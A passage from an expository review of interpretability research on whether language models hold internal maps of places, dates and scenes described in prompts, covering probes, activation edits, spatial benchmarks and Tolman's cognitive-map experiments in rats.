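The ripples also appear in Claude 3.5 Haiku's representations of character counts, which Gurnee and colleagues studied. These representations lie on a curve, even though a linear probe predicts the counts from them almost perfectly. Nearby counts had similar activations, more distant counts had negative similarity, and still more distant counts had positive similarity again.

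Gurnee and colleagues reproduced this pattern with the same calculation as for the months. They started with a table in which each point on a circle is similar only to its neighbours, then kept the five strongest eigenvectors. They also argue that the curve is useful because, if 150 counts lay on a straight line, the model would have to make some activations enormous or put neighbouring counts too close together to distinguish. A curve keeps the activations at a similar length, and the model can rotate it to compare the current count with the width of the line of text.

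The model computes this count from the lengths of the tokens it has processed, so the curve can't simply reflect how often the names of two numbers appear together. The mathematics works for any similarity that depends on distance, whatever its cause. Waves in a language model's activations are therefore consistent with the co-occurrence theory but don't prove that co-occurrence produced them.

### How far the theory reaches into language models

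The proofs cover only word embeddings, and they simplify even that case. Real co-occurrence tables have about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones, which the simplest version of the theory excludes. As a result, the theory predicts the shapes and relative sizes of the waves better than their absolute sizes.

A language model's representation of a word also changes with context, unlike a fixed word vector. In word vectors, "May" is out of place on the circle of months because "may" is also a verb. It is out of place in Gemma 2 2B too when the prompt is only that word, but when the word follows "The month of the year is", the distortion fades from layer to layer.

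Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, tested how well fixed statistics predict these changes. They averaged the attention between each pair of tokens over a large body of text, then used the averages to predict how each token's mean activation changes through the layers of models from GPT-2 to Qwen-3-14B. The predictions were accurate, and better than those from co-occurrence. Average attention was also strongly correlated with co-occurrence, and Adler and colleagues suggest this is why co-occurrence has such a visible effect on the geometry.

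### Statistics of text, or of the world?

The theory makes it less surprising that language models contain maps, because a table of pairwise word counts already contains the waves, and standard linear algebra extracts them without processing any sentences. A map that came entirely from these waves would probably fail Li and colleagues' requirement that a world model should not already be present in the data in an equally simple form.

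However, the counts have this form because of the world that people write about. In *Terabytes of tobler*, Hecht and Moxley used 22 language editions of Wikipedia to test the geographers' rule that near things are more related than distant ones. The further apart two places were, the less likely their pages were to link to each other. *Analyzing relatedness by toponym co-occurrences on web pages* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2014) found that co-occurrence between Chinese provinces also fell with distance, though slowly, with each doubling of distance reducing it by about 13%. Writers mention neighbouring places together because trade, weather and government connect them. The circle of months in the latent-variable model likewise estimates something real, the time of year.

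The two explanations describe different steps in the same process, and they make the same predictions wherever patterns in text match the world. They differ at the world wars. Years pass at the same rate in wartime, but writers connect those years in unusual ways, which produces the kinks in the word vectors. A language model that placed the war years evenly on its timeline would have corrected for a bias in its training text, which pairwise counts alone can't do.

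## Do models use the coordinates that probes find?

Soon after Gurnee and Tegmark posted their maps in October 2023, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected in his newsletter that correlations "aren't causal, semantic models". He largely accepted their results but disputed their conclusion. In the first version of their abstract, Gurnee and Tegmark said the maps supported the view that language models learn "literal world models", though they later wrote of "basic ingredients of a world model" instead. For Marcus, something counts as a world model only if a system can use it for other purposes, such as navigation or answering a new question.

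Marcus quotes a test proposed by the computer scientist Ernest Davis. The map from Llama-2-70B puts several North American cities in the middle of the Atlantic. Davis proposed asking the model how far one of these cities is from a correctly placed one, to see whether its answer matches the wrong position. He bet that it would not, and he would count that as evidence that the model does not use the map.

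The test is inconclusive because the error may come from the probe. A linear probe tends to pull its predictions towards the middle of the map, which is across the Atlantic from a Canadian town. The model could still represent the town's true position and use it to answer correctly. Davis also objected that the map treats longitude as a line whose ends never meet, but Gurnee and Tegmark chose that scale when they trained the probe. *There is a globe in your LLM*, an online post, instead trains probes to predict positions on a three-dimensional globe.

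Researchers could answer Marcus better by changing the position a model encodes for a place and checking whether the model's answers about distance, direction and climate shift to match.

### Space neurons and time neurons

As a first step, Gurnee and Tegmark looked in each layer's MLP for single neurons whose input or output weights point in nearly the same direction as the probe's weights. A neuron's input weights determine what it responds to, and its output weights determine what it adds to the activation. Some of these neurons track location or date quite well on their own, for every type of item in the lists. One in layer 19 of Llama-2-7B has a correlation of 0.77 with the release dates of artworks.

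Gurnee and Tegmark regard the neurons most similar to their probes as very strong evidence that the model uses coordinates and dates, because nobody trained those neurons on either. But Llama-2-7B has about 350,000 neurons, and searching them for the closest matches to a probe could also turn up neurons that respond to language or climate and track location only as a side effect.

The interventions provide more direct evidence. Gurnee and Tegmark held the layer-19 neuron at a fixed value while the model read a prompt about a work. The prompt named the work and its creator and ended "was written in 19", so the next token would give the decade. Changing the neuron's value changed the predicted decade for all three works they tried, a famous song, a film and a book. This is impressive for a change to one neuron, though three famous works are a small sample.

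They also set single neurons to zero while Llama-2-7B processed Wikipedia articles, and listed the ten points in the text where its next-token prediction worsened most.

| Neuron set to zero | Tokens the model then predicted worse | Largest rise in loss |
|---|---|---|
| Space neuron 1 | Climate codes (7 of 10), temperatures, a month | 2.11 |
| Space neuron 2 | "Europe" (5 of 10), "Western", "Southern" | 1.97 |
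| Time neuron 1 | Titles of songs and albums, mostly from the 1990s | 2.25 |
| Time neuron 2 (layer 19) | Mostly titles, and digits of years (2 of 10) | 1.08 |

The climate codes come from the Köppen system, in which "Aw" stands for tropical savanna. A 2.11 rise in loss means that the probability of the correct code fell to about an eighth of its previous value.

So the model uses these neurons, but the lists don't show that it uses them as coordinates. All seven climate codes are for tropical climates, so the first neuron may mark the tropics rather than measure latitude. The second looks like a label for Europe. Labels for large regions could also explain how probes place countries missing from their training data, and these results fit that explanation at least as well as they fit a map. The lists also include only the ten worst cases for each neuron and no comparison neurons.

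### Moving a city

Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *More than Correlation*, set out to answer the criticism that the maps were mere statistical correlation. They used two small models, DeBERTa-v2 (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-Neo (1.3 billion). After training a probe for latitude and longitude, they edited a city's activation h in small steps:

h ← h − ∂L/∂h

L is the probe's error, so each step moves the activation in the direction that reduces the error fastest. Reversing the step's sign makes the error grow.

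In the first test, a separate classifier read the city's country from the model's last layer. Edits towards the true position improved the classifier's accuracy, reversed edits reduced it, and random noise had no effect. Editing Tokyo towards the coordinates of Buenos Aires raised the scores for Argentina and Brazil and lowered those for Japan, China and South Korea, but not by enough to change the classifier's answer.

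This test can succeed even if the layers after the edit don't use it. Each layer adds to the activation it receives, so part of an edit made in the middle of the network can pass straight through to the last layer. The second test avoids this problem. GPT-Neo had to continue the text "[city] is located in the country of", and Chen and colleagues edited only the activation at the last token of the city's name. The edit could affect the next word only if attention carried it to the end of the text.

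| Change after 80 steps | Towards the true position | Away from it |
|---|---|---|
| Share of countries correct | +0.0018 | −0.50 |
| Correct country among top five | +0.0035 | −0.70 |
| Average score of the correct country | +0.012 | −9.25 |

Chen and colleagues suggest that the model was already close to its best, so better coordinates could help little, while removing them did severe damage. The size of the edits could also explain the difference. With a linear probe and squared error, a step towards the true position might shrink the error by 10%, and a reversed step would then increase it by 10%. After 80 steps, an error of 5 degrees would shrink almost to zero or grow to more than 10,000 degrees. No place on Earth has such a position, and an edit that large could ruin the prediction whatever the direction represents. Chen and colleagues report no random edits of equal size for this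 test. The improvement from better coordinates is therefore cleaner evidence than the damage, and it amounts to about two more correct cities in every thousand.

A change in the predicted country also can't show whether a model has a map or only a set of country labels. As Barenholtz's figures showed, nearly all the variance in latitude lies between countries, so a direction that predicts latitude will mostly separate one country from another. Edits along that direction would change the predicted country even if the model had only country labels.

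### Moving a birth year or a longitude

Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, asked Llama 2 about six properties of well-known people and places: year of birth, year of death, population, elevation, longitude and latitude. They used 1,000 people or places for each property. They then used partial least squares, a regression method, to find the few directions in the activations that best predicted the model's own answers, rather than the true values. In the 13-billion-parameter model, seven directions predicted its answers about birth years with an R² of 0.91. R² was at least 0.79 for every property except elevation, where it was 0.43.

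Next they moved the activations of 100 other names along these directions, in 80 steps per direction. The unedited model correctly gave Karl Popper's birth year as 1902. Moving his activations along one direction changed the answer from 1880 at one end to 2012 at the other. Across the test names, the rank correlation between the size of the edit and the answer was 0.84 for birth year, 0.88 for elevation and 0.55 for longitude. Elevation was the hardest property to predict from activations but one of the easiest to edit, so a probe's score is a poor predictor of how well edits along a direction control the model's answer.

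The edits also changed things they should not have. One small step along the population direction took the German town of Zittau from 40,000 people into the millions, and larger steps took it to 7.5 billion, roughly the population of the Earth at the time. The direction may stand for something like "a large number" rather than "a larger town". When Heinzerling and Inui edited one property and asked about another, the second answer tended to move as well:

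| Average rank correlation with the size of the edit | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B |
|---|---|---|
| Property they meant to change | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| Other properties | 0.53 | 0.58 |

Some spillover is correct, since people born later usually die later. But in the smaller model, an edit to one property moved the others almost as reliably. (The average of 0.85 for the larger model is hard to reconcile with its 0.55 for longitude, so small differences between these figures mean little.)

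Heinzerling and Inui leave open whether editing a date also changes the model's answers to other questions, such as whether Einstein or Popper was born first. Checking this would be the temporal equivalent of Davis's test. If the edit changed only the answer to "In what year was Karl Popper born?", the model would not be using the year as a position on a timeline.

### Why a successful edit can mislead

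An edit can change a stored value that later steps use, or it can directly make a particular output more likely. Suppose a model is keeping a running total of 3, and we edit the total to 7. If the next instruction is "add 2", the model should answer 9, and if it is "double it", the model should answer 14. An edit that only made "9" more likely would produce 9 both times.

In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to write down the state of a small puzzle after every move. They then flipped one part of the state inside the activation without changing the written text. In two versions of the puzzle, the model applied the next move to the edited state 80% and 91% of the time, compared with about 2% after random edits. When they swapped the next move for another, the result changed accordingly, so the edit did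 change what the model computed from.

Shih and colleagues compared this with a common steering method, the function vector. Researchers build one by averaging the outputs of selected attention heads over prompts that demonstrate a task, such as translating English into Spanish. Adding the vector can make the model perform the task even when the examples in the prompt are scrambled. If the vector works by recreating the model's normal state, copying the activation from a correct prompt into the same layer should work too. The table gives the effect of each edit as a share of the effect of copying the correct activations into that layer and every later one.

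| Edit at one layer | Qwen, present to past tense | Llama, English to Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Activation copied from a correct prompt | 0.014 | −0.015 |
| Function vector, scaled to the natural change | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| Function vector at working strength | 0.544 | 0.824 |

At the strength where steering worked, the vector was 77 times as long as the natural change in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. So it altered the answers without recreating the state that the model normally reaches at that layer. In Qwen, a vector for a different task worked slightly better when Shih and colleagues scaled it to the same length. They tested one task and one layer in each model, chosen because steering worked well there, so they can't say how common this is.

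Even moderate edits can go wrong if the model's representation is curved. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) compared two ways of changing which numbers a model predicts next. Moving activations in a straight line tended to miss the intended distribution of predictions, while moving them along the curve of natural activations came much closer to it. The waves that word statistics produce for dates and places are also curved, so pushing activations straight along a probe's direction may move them out of the region where real cities lie.

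Some of the geographic edits are more open to this doubt than others. Chen and colleagues' reversed edits are the clearest case of an unnatural push. Heinzerling and Inui based the size of their edits on the range they found among real names, but they applied each edit in five layers and at up to four tokens, so the combined push may be larger than any natural difference. The same doubt applies to edits of scenes described in a prompt. *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that editing an object's position changed the model's answer as intended 74.3% of the time.

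A geographic version of the puzzle test is easy to design. It could use a town at 45 degrees north and two cities on the same meridian, one at 40 degrees and the other at 60. The town is about 555 kilometres from the first city and 1,665 from the second. An edit that moves the town to 55 degrees should reverse these distances, so the model's answer should rise for the first city and fall for the second. If the edit represented only "a larger number", both answers would rise. None of the three studies of geographic edits tried such a test.

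### Do new places join the map?

If a model answers all its questions about a place from one map, it should have to learn a new place's position only once. Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, tested this in small networks trained only on geometry tasks about 5,075 real cities, each identified by a code such as c_1234 instead of a name. The networks never received coordinates. One task was to complete distance lines such as "dist(c_0865,c_4879)=769". The other six covered angles, compass directions, perimeters, the areas of triangles, whether a city lies inside a shape, and whether two lines cross.

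Networks that learned a single task arranged the cities quite differently depending on the task, in thread-like strands for distance and on a surface for angles. Networks that learned two or three tasks arranged them more similarly, even when they had no task in common. Their similarity reached about 0.85 in the later layers, where 1 means the same arrangement. When a network learned all seven tasks, a plot of its principal components looked like a world map, without the help of a probe.

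The tasks also seem to share this map. No network learned to tell whether two lines cross when trained on that task alone, but networks did learn it when trained on any one of the other tasks as well. Park suggests that the other task supplies coordinates that the network can use for the crossing task.

Park then added 100 invented cities in the Atlantic, collectively called Atlantis, and continued training the seven-task network on questions about them. Training on angle questions alone improved its answers about Atlantis on all seven tasks, while training on distance questions alone improved only its answers about distance. When Park combined distance with a second task, the network usually generalised less well than it had after training on the better of the two alone.

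The distances contained enough information to locate the new cities. On a flat map, distances to three known cities that are not in a line fix a position, and the network was trained on 100,000 examples, roughly a thousand for each new city. But it apparently stored what it learned outside the shared map. Park trained a linear probe on the original cities and applied it to Atlantis. The probe's errors were almost ten times as large when the extra training had included distance as when it had not. A network that learned about Atlantis from the start placed it as accurately as any other city, so the mid-ocean location did not cause the errors.

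So a network can have a shared map of the places it has already learned and still fail to add a new place to it. This makes Davis's question about distances look harder, since a model might give correct distances for a town but not its direction. The result may not carry over to language models, because Park's networks are small and learned from formulas, while a language model learns about a new town from many kinds of sentences at once. Park also doesn't know why distance is the task that causes trouble.

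### From known streets to unknown ones

In a related test of language models, Chu and colleagues trained gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-12B on the Airbnb descriptions from Los Angeles and London. They then asked the models to describe places in parts of each city left out of the training data. As a baseline, they copied the descriptions of the four nearest places in the training data. Scores again measure similarity to what the hosts wrote.

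| How the model received the location | Los Angeles | London |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour baseline | 0.521 | 0.531 |
| Number of a grid square | 0.489–0.493 | 0.508–0.524 |
| Coordinates as text | 0.533–0.542 | 0.552–0.560 |
| Continuous encoding | 0.543–0.552 | 0.561–0.562 |

The ranges cover the three models. With coordinates as text, all three beat the baseline by a small margin in both cities, so they had learned more than which descriptions belong to which coordinates. Descriptions drawn at random scored 0.441 for Los Angeles and 0.466 for London on places in the training data, so copying from the neighbours accounts for most of the improvement over chance. A model can also gain a little by writing a typical description of the area, which avoids the oddities of any one listing.

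The continuous encoding turns a location into 144 numbers that vary smoothly across the city, and the model receives these instead of the written coordinates. The encoding worked better in the unseen areas, while written coordinates gave the best overall results on places from the training data. This makes sense because an exact coordinate is a good label for memorising a place, but its digits are a poor guide to what is nearby. Part of the map therefore came from the researchers, since the encoding already places neighbours close together and the model only has to learn what to write about them.

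Chu and colleagues also used the generated descriptions to train a separate program that locates a place from its description. In London, the share of places that fell within the 1% of the city's area the program ranked most likely rose from 55.1% to 56.0% with descriptions from the best language model. Before the extra training on the two cities, the language models' activations for different coordinates formed groups scattered almost at random across the map. So even if a probe can read a map from a model's activations for place names, that map may not be available when the model receives the same places as coordinates.

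### Maps from answers alone

Researchers can also test for a consistent map by asking a model questions, without access to its activations. In *Geo-Spatial Concept Probing of Large Language Models*, Radouane, Moreno and Tamine (2026) asked small open models about English electoral wards, for example whether Prescot is west of Todmorden. They counted an answer as consistent only if the model also got the opposite question right. A model that answered yes to everything would get half of the questions right but none of the pairs.

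Radouane and colleagues tested Llama, Mistral and Qwen models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters and found moderate accuracy on multiple-choice questions and low consistency on yes-or-no questions. A model that took every answer from one internal map would be more consistent. But performance did not improve even when the researchers put the measured distance and a definition of "close" in the question. The models were therefore failing partly at the questions themselves, which a good internal map would not have fixed.

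Larger models can calculate well from coordinates in the prompt. On *GPSBench*, GPT-5.1 scored 99.9% on both distances and compass bearings between two given points, which require a formula but no knowledge of the Earth's surface. Gemini 2.5 Pro was worse at such calculations overall but better than GPT-5.1 at naming the city at a given point. Further training on the benchmark improved models' geometry but weakened their knowledge of places. Knowing where places are and calculating with positions therefore seem to be partly separate abilities. That would explain how a model can calculate directions correctly and still put Portland south of Toronto when given only their names.

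The most striking maps come from *How Does a Blind Model See the Earth?* (2025), a blog post published under the name henry. He took points from a grid covering the globe, usually two degrees apart, and asked models separately whether each point was over land or water. He then coloured each point by the probability the model gave to the answer "Land". The map from the smallest Qwen 2.5 model, with half a billion parameters, shows the whole Earth as land. The map from the 7-billion-parameter model has separate blobs roughly where the Americas, Eurasia and Oceania should be. The maps from Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4.1 have recognisable coastlines.

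Henry argues that the blobs are evidence against memorisation, because a model that had memorised towns' coordinates should show spikes of land around populated places. The small models show smooth ellipses instead, which does count against a simple lookup table. But almost any system that fits a smooth function to two numbers will produce blobs before coastlines, whether or not it connects those numbers with places. One of the Qwen maps also has a cross where latitude and longitude are the same number. Nothing on the Earth's surface corresponds to that cross, so the model was responding in part to the digits in the question.

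Readers of the post pointed out that the training data probably contains many coordinates from Wikipedia and geographical databases. The maps may also understate what a model knows, as they would for a person who can sketch the continents but never learned their latitudes. A version of Qwen further trained for programming produced a much worse map than the original model, and it is unclear whether it lost geographic knowledge or only the ability to answer this kind of question.

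The land-and-water maps and the probes' maps may be unrelated, since the first start from coordinates and the second from names. One reader proposed a question that would connect them, asking whether a point a given number of miles north and east of Paris is on land or water. To answer without looking anything up, a model has to locate Paris, calculate the new position and find it on its map of the coastline. The reader expected the resulting map to be most accurate near Paris and more distorted farther away.

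## Do models build a map of a scene described in the prompt?

A model can draw on thousands of documents about Cairo to place it in North Africa. But no training text records where the lamp is in a prompt such as "The cup is to the left of the book. The lamp is above the cup." The model cannot get the answer from stored associations with the word "lamp", so a probe that recovers the layout must be using something the model computed from the prompt.

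This removes the main rival explanation for the geographic maps but introduces another, which is that a probe may detect the words "left" and "above" in the prompt rather than positions.

### One sentence, one relation

Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, built sentences such as "The cup is above the table" from a single template, using 61 household objects and six spatial relations. They took activations from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct at the last word of each sentence and trained probes to predict the relation. They then tested the probes on sentences with objects absent from the probes' training data. Linear probes were right almost 100% of the time in all three layers tested, and nonlinear probes did no better.

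The probe can't have memorised pairs such as "cup" and "table", because the objects were new. But each relation was always worded the same way, so a probe that detected the word "above" would also score 100%. Tehenan and colleagues report no control that separates the word from the position, such as describing one layout in several ways.

They also tested whether the probe's directions are arranged like directions in space, with "above" opposite "below", for instance. In the table, a cosine of 1 means that two relations point in exactly opposite directions, and 0 means that they are perpendicular. The figures are for layer 24, before and after reducing the directions to their three strongest principal components. The last column gives the success rate of the steering test described below.

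| Pair | Full activations | Three components | Steering success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above / below | 0.447 | 0.978 | 100% / 100% |
| Left / right | 0.964 | 0.997 | 100% / 79% |
| In front / behind | 0.113 | 0.995 | 62% / 5% |

The near-perfect opposites in the middle column are less impressive than they look, because the reduction can produce them. Suppose all six directions have length 1 and the three pairs are perpendicular to one another. Each pair then varies along the difference between its members and along their sum. "In front" and "behind", with a cosine of −0.113, have a variance of 1.113 along their difference and 0.887 along their sum. The other two differences have variances of 1.447 and 1.964, so the three strongest components are the three differences. Keeping only those components makes each pair perfectly opposite, even if its members were only slightly opposed before the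 reduction.

The directions for "left" and "right" are opposite even without dimensionality reduction. This could reflect a spatial axis, but "to the left of" and "to the right of" also differ by only one word, so a classifier needs just one direction to tell them apart.

Spatial relations also combined roughly as positions would. In the three-component space, the activation for "diagonally above and to the right" was close to the sum of the activations for "above" and "right", but in the full activation space the average cosine similarity between the two was only 0.40. Activations that merely recorded which words the sentence contained would also add up this way.

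For the steering test, Tehenan and colleagues added a relation's direction to the activation just before the model answered a question about where an object was. This succeeded 74.3% of the time overall, but the rate varied widely between relations. It worked every time for "to the left of" and almost never for "behind". They suggest that "in front of" is hard to steer because it spans several tokens, but "to the left of" also has several words, and "behind" is a single word. They report no comparison with random directions.

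Because the edit comes right before the answer, it may simply make the word "above" more likely. A better test would use three objects, with a cup to the left of a book and the book to the left of a lamp. Moving the book to the far right should reverse the model's answer about the book and the lamp but not its answer about the cup and the book.

### Layouts described in several ways

In *Polar probe linearly decodes semantic structures from LLMs*, Diego-Simón, Orhan and colleagues (2026) dealt with several of these problems. They placed objects on a grid and described every pair of neighbours in random order, choosing at random between equivalent wordings such as "The ball is left of the plane" and "The plane is right of the ball". They then listed all the objects in a fixed order at the end of the prompt and took the activations from that list. A probe could no longer rely on which object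 came first or on how far apart two names were in the text.

Their probe applies one set of weights, B, to the difference between the activations of two objects:

δ = B(hᵢ − hⱼ)

The length of δ should match the number of steps between the objects, and its direction should match the relation between them. In Llama-3.1-8B, the rank correlation peaked at about 0.80 for the true number of steps and at 0.50 to 0.70 for the type of relation. These figures also cover four other kinds of structure, including family trees and metro maps. Probes on an untrained network of the same design scored close to zero.

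This is better evidence than a probe for "above", because this probe has to recover which object is on which side. But the result for distance is weaker than it looks. Neighbours always shared a sentence and other pairs never did, so a record of which objects appeared together would be enough to tell them apart.

Changing the wording of the relations lowered the scores only modestly, which counts against the idea that the probe merely detects particular words. New object names lowered the scores much more. The probe was trained on only 13 names, so it may have learned quirks of those names that the model itself doesn't use. Scores also fell as the number of objects in a layout increased. Steering along the probe's directions changed how likely the model was to answer correctly, mostly in the middle layers.

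Probes do worse on relations that the prompt never states. *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (An, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave models chains of statements such as "A is left of B" and "B is above C", and asked how the first and last objects were related. No sentence mentioned both, so the model had to combine the steps. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a linear probe predicted the relative position with an R² of 0.38 in English, 0.25 in Chinese and 0.27 in Arabic. Results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct were almost the same.

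In a further test, the prompt gave a series of moves and other transformations, and the probe predicted the final position with an R² between 0.35 and 0.46. In another, the prompt gave a series of turns, and the probe could not predict the final heading at all. The features that mattered for different tasks overlapped by only 12–18%, and the most influential features also differed between languages. If the models build maps of these scenes, they don't seem to build a single map that serves every task.

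Probes can do well even on a model that answers few questions correctly. Llama's probes did about as well as Qwen's, but Llama answered only 4% of the English relational questions and 2% of those about moves correctly, while Qwen answered 49% and 62%. Llama's scores were far below guessing, so it was probably failing to answer in the required format.

Replacing Qwen's middle-layer activations with those from a different series of moves shifted its answers towards the position where that series ends. *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models* (2026) also swaps internal representations and measures the effect using the model's answers rather than a probe.

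### One grid in six formats

A map should stay the same when the same scene arrives in a different format. Martorell (2025), in *From Text to Space*, tested this with a game on a 5 × 5 grid, in which the model moves an agent towards a goal one step at a time. The prompt gave the state of the grid in one of six formats:

- coordinates, as JSON (a standard data format) or in chess notation
- a picture of the grid made of symbols or words
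- a prose description by row or by column

Martorell ran 100 games per format with each of six Llama 3 models. The models with 1 and 3 billion parameters mostly did no better than random moves, which reached the goal about 10% of the time. The 70- and 90-billion-parameter models succeeded at least 74% of the time in every format, and the 90B model reached 98% with JSON coordinates. The 8B model succeeded 66% of the time with JSON but at most 30% with any format that had no coordinates.

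High success with coordinates is not strong evidence of a map. If the agent is at x = 1 and the goal is at x = 4, the model only has to compare two numbers to determine that the agent should go right. Success with the symbol and prose formats is more informative, because the model has to extract the positions before it can compare them.

Martorell then trained linear probes on the 8B model to predict which cells held the agent and the goal. Probes trained on one format worked on that format but mostly failed on the others, though performance dropped less between similar formats, such as the two kinds of coordinates. The agent's position can therefore be decoded, but the way the model represents it depends heavily on the prompt's format.

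The formats may still share a map even though the probe failed to transfer between them. A probe trained on one format relies on whatever predicts position best in that format, including details specific to it. Switching formats also changes the average activation, which can shift every prediction by a constant and push R² far below zero even if the predicted positions are still in the right order. The test would be fairer if researchers subtracted each format's average activation, as Barenholtz did with countries, and trained the probe on five formats before testing it on the sixth.

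Martorell did find signs of a shared representation. Across all six formats, 448 individual units correlated with the agent's horizontal position, 258 with its vertical position and 373 with whether it was at the edge of the grid, far more than in comparisons with shuffled units. But no unit tracked one particular location in every format, so none resembled the place cells in an animal's brain. If the 8B model has an abstract map, it seems to consist of axes and borders rather than individual locations.

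It is unclear whether the model needs these units. With the position-tracking units silenced, its success rate was 62%, compared with 59% for the intact model. The model may store the same information elsewhere, or it may rely on the JSON-specific parts of its representation. Martorell tried to test the second possibility by silencing every unit that predicted correct moves in JSON, but these made up almost 60% of the total, and the model stopped producing coherent actions.

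### Layouts that the prompt never describes

In "ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations" (2025), Park, Lee and colleagues used prompts with no spatial words. They arranged 16 unrelated words, such as "apple" and "sand", on a 4 × 4 grid and took a random walk between neighbouring cells. The prompt listed the words in the order the walk reached them. They averaged Llama-3.1-8B's activations for each word over the most recent 50 tokens and plotted the first two principal components. As the walk grew longer, the plotted words formed a recognisable, slightly uneven grid. When the researchers arranged words in a ring instead, the plotted words formed a ring.

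To measure how well the activations fit the hidden layout, they used Dirichlet energy, which adds up the squared distances between the activations of neighbours:

E = Σ ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖², summed over neighbouring words i and j

If "apple", "car", "bird" and "water" are in a row and have the values 1, 2, 3 and 4, the energy is 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. If "car" and "bird" swap values, the energy rises to 4 + 1 + 4 = 9. In Llama, the energy reached its minimum shortly before the model became good at predicting a valid next word. Park and colleagues suggest that the model implicitly searches for an arrangement with low energy. They prove that, except in degenerate cases, the two strongest components of such an arrangement give the standard drawing of the graph. For a ring, these components are the same slow waves that word counts produce for the months.

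The model retained what it had learned in training alongside the layout in the prompt. When the days of the week were placed on a ring in a scrambled order, the two strongest components of the model's representations still showed the normal week, and the next two showed the new ring. With enough context, the model still followed the new order in its predictions.

A much simpler process can also produce a ring. Suppose ten words start with unrelated vectors of length 1, and the model adds the vector of the previous word to each one. Over a long walk, each word's average is its own vector plus half of each neighbour's. The dot product of a word's average with itself is 1.5, with the next word's 1, with the one after that 0.25, and with all others 0. Similarity depends only on distance around the ring, so the strongest components form a circle, even though no step infers that the words are on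 a ring. This process would not explain why the shapes keep improving over long contexts, so it may account for only part of the result.

Models make little use of these shapes, whatever produces them. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) reproduced the shapes in three Gemma 3 models and OLMo 2 13B, then gave the models tasks that depended on the layout. The models could continue a walk that was already part of their own reply. They did much worse when the walk was in the user's message and they had to give the next word in a new reply, even though the shape in their activations was just as clear.

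In a harder task, the prompt gave the walk, then pairs of words connected by a rule, such as "two steps down". The model had to apply the rule to a new word. The open models reached at most about 40% accuracy with this rule on a 4 × 4 grid. When the prompt stated every word's coordinates, some exceeded 75%, so the rule itself was not the main obstacle.

The grid shape was also weaker when the same words appeared in the example pairs than when they appeared in the walk. We would expect this if the shape came partly from mixing in the previous word, because the previous word in the pairs is no longer a neighbour on the grid. Lepori and colleagues describe the representations as largely "inert", meaning they are present in the activations but unavailable for a new task.

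GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which can write out their reasoning before answering, did better when the words were on a line, but their accuracy collapsed on grids. Gemini 2.5 Pro made almost no errors when it was given the coordinates. Working out a hidden layout was much harder for these models than using one they had been given.

### Do the answers fit a map?

Researchers tested models with questions about described layouts before looking for representations of those layouts inside the models. In *Evaluating Spatial Understanding of Large Language Models* (2023), Yamada, Bao and colleagues described walks that returned to an earlier spot and asked which object was there. GPT-4 was right 71% of the time on a square grid, where guessing would give 12.5%, but did worse than guessing on a hexagonal grid. They suggested that GPT-4 had seen more square grids in its training data, in tables and city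 plans.

Newer models still struggle when a question requires a change of viewpoint. Pan, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Build World Models From Text?*, described 100 simulated homes in eight languages and tested 13 models at six levels of difficulty. The easiest questions asked for facts about single objects. Harder ones asked for directions from another viewpoint, for the state of the home after a series of events, or for a structured list of all the objects and what contains what. These are average scores across the eight languages, in per cent, with partial credit for the lists:

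| | Change of viewpoint | After events | Structured list |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 29 | 40 | 74 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 21 | 43 | 63 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 22 | 61 | 84 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16 | 31 | 56 |
| People | 0 | 41 | not tested |

Every model that scored above 40% on the simplest facts scored less than half as high on viewpoint questions. The pattern held for models with up to 32 billion parameters, but Pan and colleagues tested none of the frontier models of late 2026. *SpatialText* (2026), a benchmark based on descriptions of indoor scenes, found a similar split. Models did well on stated facts and on directions fixed to the room, but failed when they had to adopt the viewpoint of someone inside it. Some errors came from common associations, such as one between beds and north, so using a new layout does not entirely remove the influence of training text.

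The human scores make it harder to conclude that the models lack a map. Native speakers read the same text without taking notes and got none of the viewpoint questions right in any language. People do form maps of rooms, so failing these questions can't show that someone has none. The human pilot had as few as three people per language, and skipped questions counted as wrong. Pan and colleagues attribute the failures to the difficulty of holding a whole scene in memory from text alone.

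If they are right, writing down intermediate steps should help. Asking models to reason in writing raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score on the English viewpoint questions from 10% to 43%, but lowered Qwen2.5-7B's by 16 percentage points. Pan and colleagues plan to give both people and models a notepad. They predict that average scores on viewpoint questions will rise from about 14% to between 35% and 50%, while scores on questions about stated facts will barely change.

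## What must a representation do to count as a cognitive map or a world model?

Someone can fail a spatial test despite having a map, as Pan and colleagues' volunteers illustrate, or pass without having one. Both problems are familiar from research on rats, where the idea of a cognitive map began.

### Shortcuts in a maze

The American psychologist Edward Tolman made the term "cognitive map" famous in a 1948 article, *Cognitive Maps in Rats and Men*. Many psychologists at the time thought that a rat learns a maze as a chain of responses, such as turning left at a certain junction, and that food at the end strengthens each response. Tolman cited latent learning as evidence against this view. Rats that had wandered through a maze without a reward had learned its layout, but they showed it only once there was food to reach.

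Tolman's other main evidence was a shortcut experiment that he and two colleagues published in 1946, described in *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on* (Duvelle and Grieves, 2026). Tolman's team trained 56 rats to cross a platform and follow a winding runway to food. They then blocked the runway and added 18 straight paths fanning out from the platform, one of which led almost to where the food had been. Of the 53 rats that chose a path, 19 (36%) took that one, compared with 8% expected by chance if six paths on the far side are excluded. Tolman concluded that the rats had learned where the food was, and not only how to get there.

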